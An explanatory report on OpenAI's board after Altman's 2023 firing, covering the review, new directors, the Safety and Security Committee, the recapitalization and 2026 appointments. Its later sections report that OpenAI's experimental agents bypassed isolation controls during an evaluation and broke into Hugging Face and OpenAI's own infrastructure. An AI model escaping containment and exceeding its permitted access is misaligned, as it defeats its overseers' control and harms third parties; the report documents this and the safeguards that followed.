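# The OpenAI board after November 2023: members, powers and views on AI risk

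## The November 2023 agreement and the review of Altman's firing

The OpenAI board governs the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. The technology behind ChatGPT was vastly expensive to develop, as Axios noted in *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take large investments from Microsoft and others, while the nonprofit stayed in charge. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out its directors, but OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance and, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis, little recourse against its board. The directors owed their duty to the mission. David Schizer, a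 former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this principle to a jury in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company. He said that a nonprofit has no owners, and that one of its board's most important responsibilities is to select and evaluate the chief executive, and to dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

In November 2023 the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who chaired it; chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On Friday 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman, removed him and Brockman from the board, and announced that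 Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They never gave a detailed account of their reasons. Brockman resigned from the company. By Monday evening more than 700 of roughly 750 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Investors could not vote the directors out, but a mass departure of staff would have left the board with little to govern.

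### Choosing three directors

The two sides negotiated through intermediaries. According to SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg, Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky represented Altman, while Emmett Shear, whom the board had just hired as interim chief executive, represented D'Angelo and the other directors. Bret Taylor mediated. Altman wanted his job back and wanted the sitting directors to leave. One arrangement under discussion would also have put him on a transitional board.

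Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle under which Altman would return as chief executive and a new initial board would consist of Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman agreed to stay off the board for the time being. He also accepted an independent investigation into the events that led to his firing, a source familiar with the matter told Axios. A source familiar with the outgoing directors' thinking told Axios that they had still gained something from the agreement, because D'Angelo kept one seat for them.

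D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and then took part in the talks about bringing him back, so he gave the outgoing directors some continuity and was someone Altman could deal with. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce and a co-founder of the AI company Sierra, had already mediated between the two camps. The role of Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and former president of Harvard University, is less clear. Altman later thanked both Taylor and Summers for putting their lives on hold during the crisis, which suggests that Summers was also involved before the deal. Taylor and Summers have since written that the prior board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve.

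Altman's side of the choice is better documented because of Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers showed the jury a thread of text messages from 21 November 2023 between Altman and three Microsoft executives: chief executive Satya Nadella, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported from the unredacted exhibit that the four spent the day discussing candidates for the board. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and the venture investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft in AI.

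By evening Altman had proposed the three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive only. Smith objected to Summers, calling him smart "but so mercurial", and thought the choice was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the state of the negotiations. He called it "bullshit", said he wanted to save the company, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number. Altman's messages suggest that he was settling for a compromise, which makes it hard to describe Summers as his hand-picked ally.

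They also show Altman seeking Microsoft's consent. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread revealed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board in which it held no formal role. Nadella answered in testimony reported by GeekWire that Altman and other insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports both sides. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates, and none of its preferred names made the initial board. When asked what Microsoft could have done about that, Nadella said "None." But Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director less than four months later.

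In court, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the new board came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that he had wanted a board with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

### The board's tasks

According to SiliconANGLE, a source told The Verge that the initial board's only purpose was to vet and appoint a larger board of up to nine people, who would then reset OpenAI's governance. Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November that Altman and Microsoft each wanted a seat on the larger board.

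Taylor set out the programme in public a week later. On 29 November OpenAI published the messages that Altman and Taylor had sent to its staff. Taylor promised:

- a qualified and diverse board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy"
- an independent committee of the board to oversee a review of the recent events
- a better governance structure, which users, customers, employees, partners and community members could trust
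- a non-voting observer for Microsoft, meaning someone who attends board meetings but has no vote.

The observer seat addressed Nadella's main complaint, which was that Microsoft had learned of the firing without warning. He said afterwards that "surprises are bad", as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*. An observer would at least have known about such a decision in advance. The arrangement lasted less than eight months. By 10 July 2024 Microsoft had given up its seat and Apple was not going to take one, as Meyer (2024) reported in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*.

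### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers made up the independent committee, which OpenAI calls the Special Committee. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 retained WilmerHale, whose partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. Over the next three months the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They looked at the management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, and at others that the lawyers identified themselves.

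On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of a few paragraphs. WilmerHale's central finding was that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman had led to the firing. It also concluded that the board's 17 November statement about Altman's candour had accurately described its decision and reasons, though this does not establish whether the board was right about him.

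WilmerHale found that the directors did not fire Altman out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. OpenAI's leaders have since quoted this finding more than any other from the review. Taylor told reporters that the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024). In the days after the firing, board members had likewise insisted that neither "malfeasance" nor "safety" was behind it.

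WilmerHale criticised how the prior board had handled the firing. It found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Nadella's testimony two years later supports this part of the findings. He called the handling of the firing "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons, Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

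The last finding was that the prior board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the directors were free either to keep him or to dismiss him. WilmerHale did not say, at least in the published text, which they should have done. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim than the wording supports.

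The Special Committee recommended that the board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both.

### The board of March 2024

The same day's announcements enlarged the board. Altman rejoined it, and OpenAI (2024) named three new directors.

Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who headed product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she helped lead the development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco from 2009 to 2014 and chief executive of the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. When she joined OpenAI's board, she was also on the board of the drugmaker Pfizer and the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and had earlier served on Facebook's board.

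Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the US Supreme Court and became a partner at Williams & Connolly, where her clients included Bill and Hillary Clinton. She later served as general counsel of Sony Corporation and president of Sony Entertainment, and had experience on three public-company boards, including Paramount Global's.

Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and a director of the e-commerce company Shopify. Before that she spent a decade at Facebook and ran its main app from 2019 to 2021, according to Singh and Bajwa's *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?*

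With Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo and Altman, that makes seven directors. Gerut reported that Brockman would rejoin as well, which would make eight, but OpenAI's announcements name Altman as the only returning director and mention Brockman only as one of the company's leaders.

OpenAI said it had chosen the newcomers for their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. Taylor's promise in November had also covered safety, but none of the three biographies that OpenAI published mentions work on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI until the end of 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. OpenAI did call the appointments a first step in expanding the board.

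The board also adopted new corporate governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees, including one on mission and strategy. The measure most relevant to the events of 2023 was an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. A board that oversees a company from outside depends on what managers tell it, and the prior board had come to doubt what Altman told it. A hotline gives staff another way to report problems, but directors still need to be able to trust the chief executive.

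### The former directors' account

OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. Gerut observed that the summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to Altman's dismissal. The two men who oversaw the review owed their seats to the agreement that had brought Altman back, and they were judging a rehiring that had already happened. A finding that Altman should be removed would have reopened the crisis that their appointment had ended. This does not show that they influenced the lawyers, but it gives outsiders more reason to want the full report.

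In May 2024 two of the witnesses, Toner and McCauley (2024), drew on their experience of Altman to argue for regulation in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, an article for The Economist. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, which had a nonprofit in charge and a board with a mandate to protect the mission. They had been cautiously optimistic about that design when they joined, in 2018 and 2021, but they judged that it had not worked. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must start building effective rules now.

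They attributed the firing to long-standing patterns in Altman's behaviour, which they said had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", The Decoder reported. Toner gave more detail in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered the same week. She said the board took no action for years because Altman always had an innocuous explanation ready. In October 2023, she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. All four directors who voted to dismiss him, she said, had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

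Taylor and Summers rejected the claims in The Economist within days. They wrote that their first step on joining the board had been to commission an outside review, and that Toner and McCauley had both given it ample input. They read its findings as rejecting the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. In six months of nearly daily contact, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They responded to Toner's complaints about the release of ChatGPT by saying that it had started as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They regretted that she kept returning to matters that the review had examined thoroughly. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported that they agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation,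 in the same week that OpenAI formed a safety and security committee led by the board.

The reply is strongest on procedure, because WilmerHale had access to documents and witnesses on every side, while Toner and McCauley offered the public only their recollections. It is weaker on substance, because it does not quite address the former directors' complaint, which was that Altman misled the board. WilmerHale's list of things that did not cause the firing includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board. The lawyers did find a loss of trust between the directors and the chief executive, which is what Toner described. The absence of a particular safety concern also does not refute the point about safety protocols, since directors who cannot rely on what they are told cannot tell whether a product is safe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus,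 a frequent critic of the AI industry, sided with the former directors. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he doubted that the reply was in good faith, and argued that the prior board had shown its own good faith by giving way when OpenAI's survival was at stake.

Witnesses addressed some of these claims under oath at the 2026 trial. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and listed warnings from senior leaders, resistance to oversight and lies among its concerns. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about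 a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. DW reported that Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people in business.

This testimony makes it difficult to attribute the firing to a personal falling-out with Toner, because a senior executive outside the board described similar conduct. However, the testimony came in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, and the court did not have to decide whether the prior board had been right. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

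## The safety committee, the restructuring and Summers's departure, 2024 to 2025

In March 2024 the board had a committee on mission and strategy, but OpenAI did not announce a safety committee until 28 May. Two of its best-known safety researchers, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left earlier that month. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI disbanded the team in May, less than a year after creating it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024). Leike said he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported.

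OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) without mentioning these departures. It said it had begun training its next frontier model and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board. The dates suggest that the board also wanted to reassure people who had read Leike's criticism, though OpenAI did not say so.

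Directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led the first committee. The other five members were employees: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Fortune noted that Altman's role might attract scrutiny after what Leike had said about the company's leadership. There was reason for scrutiny, since six of the nine members were either Altman or people who worked for him. The committee could only make recommendations to the board, and its four directors made up a majority of the board's seven members. The committee's members knew the company well, but it could hardly act as an independent check on Altman.

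After the 90-day review, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and Taylor left the committee, and OpenAI no longer listed any employees as members.

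### What the committee can do

In September 2024, OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", and would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". It would also approve a new framework setting out what a model must achieve before launch. Some reports give the SSC "final authority" over releases, which is more than OpenAI described.

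This wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed, and who decides when a concern has been addressed. If the committee decides, its power to delay is close to a veto. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) again described an authority to delay releases, but did not mention the full board. The board formally defined this authority in a resolution passed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not published the resolution, and critics were still asking for it two years later.

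The committee has used its power to request delays, although the public learned this only in 2026. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this testimony from the trial transcript and added that Kolter had met no pushback.

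Kolter's testimony makes it hard to dismiss the committee as a rubber stamp. It shows less about how much power the committee has, because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or over what concerns. If management agreed to each delay, whether the committee can stop a launch over the chief executive's objections has not yet been tested.

The committee's members are part-time directors who, like the prior board, depend on OpenAI's leaders for much of what they know. But OpenAI promised the committee reports on models after their release and regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. These give it other ways to find out about a problem, provided that staff recognise and report it.

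### Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi

Two of the committee's four members had joined the board only that summer. The first was Nakasone, who joined on 13 June 2024 and had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. OpenAI (2024) said it wanted his cybersecurity experience to help protect its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards, so protecting them matters for safety as well as for business.

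Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, attacked the appointment on social media. He told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, and called the choice of a former NSA director a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". He offered no evidence that intelligence agencies would gain access to users' conversations, and an outside director does not run the systems that store them. Still, OpenAI's stated reasons for the appointment were about protecting data from attackers, and did not answer Snowden's concern about protecting it from the state.

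Kolter joined on 8 August 2024 and was the first AI safety researcher on the new board. OpenAI (2024) said his work focused on safety, alignment and robustness, meaning how reliably a model behaves when someone tries to make it fail. In 2023 his team had shown that an automated search could find ways past the safeguards of large language models. His appointment partly met the complaint that the directors chosen in March had no background in AI safety. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed "a good choice to be running this". Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff and play a robust role. Another objection is to Kolter's own work for a company that sells AI safety services.

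Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined on 14 January 2025, is chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an investment firm that is part of the asset manager BlackRock. OpenAI (2025) cited his experience of corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global markets. The choice made commercial sense because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and the money to pay for it. The main objection is that GIP invests in the AI infrastructure boom, which gives Ogunlesi a financial interest in how fast the boom continues.

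### Outside interests and recusal

Like Ogunlesi, other directors had outside interests. The table lists those of directors who served in 2025. Most of the links come from Not For Private Gain, but the entry for Kolter comes from OpenAI's own account of his career.

| Director | Outside interest | Link with OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots using OpenAI's models |
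| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Ogunlesi | Chief executive of GIP | GIP is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| Kolter | Chief technical adviser to Gray Swan | Gray Swan specialises in AI safety and security |
| Altman | Investor in Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | Both companies are OpenAI partners or suppliers |

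The usual remedy is recusal, in which a director with an interest in a decision leaves the discussion and does not vote. Recusal had come up at OpenAI before the firing, after Quora launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board or at least having him recuse himself from some matters, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. D'Angelo stayed on the board.

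OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024 but has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check, for example, when Taylor must recuse himself from decisions involving Sierra or whether he has done so.

Recusal works well for a single transaction, such as a contract between OpenAI and Sierra, but is much harder to apply to decisions that affect OpenAI's whole business. D'Angelo sits on the SSC, and his company, Quora, sells access to AI models. If the committee delays a major OpenAI model, Quora may have to wait for a product its customers want. Requiring D'Angelo to step aside from every such decision would leave the committee with three members for its most important work.

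Kolter's case is different, because Gray Swan could gain if OpenAI is more cautious. In September 2024 OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendation to seek more independent testing of its models, which is the kind of work a safety and security company can sell. There is no sign that this potential gain influenced the recommendation, which many safety researchers would have made anyway. The sensible safeguard would be to keep Kolter out of any decision about which testers OpenAI hires.

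### One board becomes two

OpenAI's next restructuring gave most of these directors a second role. In December 2024 the company proposed having a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, run its business. The nonprofit would lose control of the company and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could challenge the plan because both supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Rob Bonta of California to act as well. OpenAI changed course in May and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It continued to defend the restructuring, and its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told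 Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Eight of the Foundation's nine directors, all except Kolter, also joined the company's separate board.

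Both attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the deal. The conditions that matter most for the board appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps these powers for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares.
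- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation, and a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- The SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
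- The SSC's chair, initially Kolter, may not be a director of the company. He can attend all meetings of its board and committees as an observer, and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also have no seat on the company's board.
- Independent directors must form a majority of the company's board. They may not be employees or managers, and the company's board decides whether they have other interests that could compromise their judgement.
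- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the SSC, but neither set of terms requires this. California's terms refer to a "current" Foundation director, so OpenAI could comply by removing someone from the company's board, without recruiting anyone new.

Kolter told O'Brien that the terms largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. California's memorandum supports him, since it describes the power to halt releases as one the committee "has and will continue to have". It is also clearer than OpenAI's September 2024 statement, because it gives this power to the SSC without mentioning the full board. The Foundation must now notify California before any material change to the committee's authority. A court in San Francisco would resolve disputes over the memorandum,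 which ends only if both sides agree. Jennings said she would file a lawsuit over Delaware's terms if she had to.

### The dispute over overlapping boards

Critics accept that the Foundation has these powers on paper but doubt its directors will use them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. His argument overlooks the firing of Altman, but that dismissal lasted only five days and three of the four directors responsible lost their seats, which gives their successors little encouragement to try again.

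Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes the argument most fully. A Foundation director owes a duty to the mission and to the public. When the same person acts as a director of the company, they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security. The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is valuable if the people using it care only about the mission. With the two boards nearly identical, the directors would be supervising themselves. The campaign argued that if their main loyalty were to the company, the power would be "effectively meaningless".

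It also pointed out that shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. A director who put the mission far ahead of profit could lose their seat this way. The Foundation's 26% of the shares is not enough to block a removal alone, but if it voted against one, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor. Removal is therefore fairly unlikely for now, but it would become more likely if OpenAI issued more shares and diluted the Foundation's stake.

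The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign feared that this would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution, and that it might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety does not fully remove this risk, because the Foundation could reason that a larger endowment also serves the mission.

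OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the Foundation controls the for-profit, that both have the same mission, and that the structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". It calls this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Before the restructuring closed, OpenAI had promised that the company's charter and governance would require the mission to guide safety decisions.

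This answer is most convincing on safety, where the directors have the same legal duty on both boards, so the overlap should matter less. Kolter also has no seat on the company's board to lose. The answer is weaker on other issues, such as lobbying against a regulation, where commercial and public interests may conflict. The rule that puts the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying. A lot therefore depends on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, which the published terms do not define precisely.

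The attorneys general clearly saw a risk in the overlap, because they required a second director from outside the company's board and training for everyone who serves on both. The training seems the weaker measure, since the company's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers, and a director can understand both duties and still find them hard to reconcile. More directors like Kolter would do more for the Foundation's independence, especially if the SSC had its own staff. The terms make such staffing possible by requiring the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree.

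### Simo and Summers leave

Two directors left during 2025. In May OpenAI announced that Simo would become its chief executive of applications, in charge of turning its research into products. She started in August. The exact date she left the board is unclear, but she was no longer a director when OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October. After the move she reported to Altman instead of supervising him, and the board lost an outside director with long experience of running consumer products.

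Summers resigned on 19 November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization. A congressional committee had just released emails, unrelated to his work at OpenAI, showing that he had stayed in friendly contact with the financier Jeffrey Epstein long after Epstein's 2008 conviction for soliciting prostitution from a minor. Summers had already said he would step back from public commitments, and he described his resignation as part of that decision. The board said it respected his choice and thanked him for his contributions.

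Summers had been one of the two directors who oversaw the WilmerHale review. His departure left Taylor and D'Angelo as the only members of the initial board still serving. The Foundation now had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. It had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

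## New directors and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Vélez founded Nubank, Latin America's largest digital bank, in 2013 and still runs it. Vince has led BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old, since 2022. He previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his posts included chief risk officer.

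The OpenAI Foundation praised the two men for pairing "ambitious innovation with disciplined governance" and pointed to their philanthropic work. The Brazilian business site NeoFeed reported that OpenAI wanted executives who had led large listed companies because it was strengthening its governance before its initial public offering. The offering could come as soon as 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

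The Foundation now had ten directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board, so it still needed a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Neither man's official biography mentions AI safety, although a chief risk officer has to restrain colleagues who want to take profitable risks. The share sale could also weaken the Foundation by diluting its stake in the company.

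### What the committee oversaw

On 21 July, the day it announced the two appointments, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days later a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" and with external advisers. The spokesperson did not explain what the oversight involved, such as whether the committee had chosen the advisers or would have to approve their conclusions.

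Toner, who had lost her seat on the board in 2023, was among those asking for more detail. She also wanted more visibility into "how AI companies are using their own AI internally", not only into the tests they run before a release. The SSC oversees safety and security practices across the company, but the briefings that OpenAI promised it in 2024 were mainly about major releases. OpenAI was using one of the models in the Hugging Face incident internally and had not released it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards. The committee could not have known sooner if it relied on managers for information.

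Critics argued that OpenAI's own policy already required it to stop. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that posed a "critical" risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that on a plain reading the models had reached that level, but conceded that the wording was vague enough to dispute (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*). When Nolan asked OpenAI whether it agreed, a spokesperson repeated the statement about the review and the SSC.

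On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its AI training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding success, remained on hold, while smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI also said that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

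The new safeguards included more isolated test environments and closer monitoring, and OpenAI expected them to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some training. Automated monitors must now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. Employees therefore make the first decision to stop, which makes sense because a committee of part-time directors could not react that quickly. The SSC's job is to make sure the rule is strict enough and that staff follow it.

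The SSC's part in the pause is unclear. The committee might have demanded it, approved it or only heard about it. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented the decision as a way of pacing development. Forlini's and Nolan's reports from July and August quote Brockman, Pachocki and spokespeople for OpenAI, but not Kolter or any other member of the committee. Kolter had previously treated the SSC's proceedings as confidential and described its earlier delays only under oath, so the absence of quotes is weak evidence that the committee did little. It does leave the public with only OpenAI's account of the oversight.

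OpenAI published its report on the incident on 26 August, acknowledging that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Safety cases could help the SSC a great deal, because the committee could examine a written argument before a training run and reject it. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and was still working on a framework to put them into practice.

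### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align advanced AI with human interests. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said it was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano said that rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment had made the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever".

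Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement makes him only a non-voting observer on the company's. This matters because the attorneys general had required a second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board. Christiano appears to meet that condition, about seven weeks before the deadline. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. Bonta had just opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But the Foundation would have needed a director who met the condition by October anyway, so the investigation may not explain his appointment.

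Christiano kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, but he can still take part in the SSC's decisions. The recusal should prevent him from judging models from OpenAI or its competitors on the government's behalf while he helps to govern OpenAI. It also means that CAISI loses his help with evaluations, one of the subjects he knows best.

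### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

About three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

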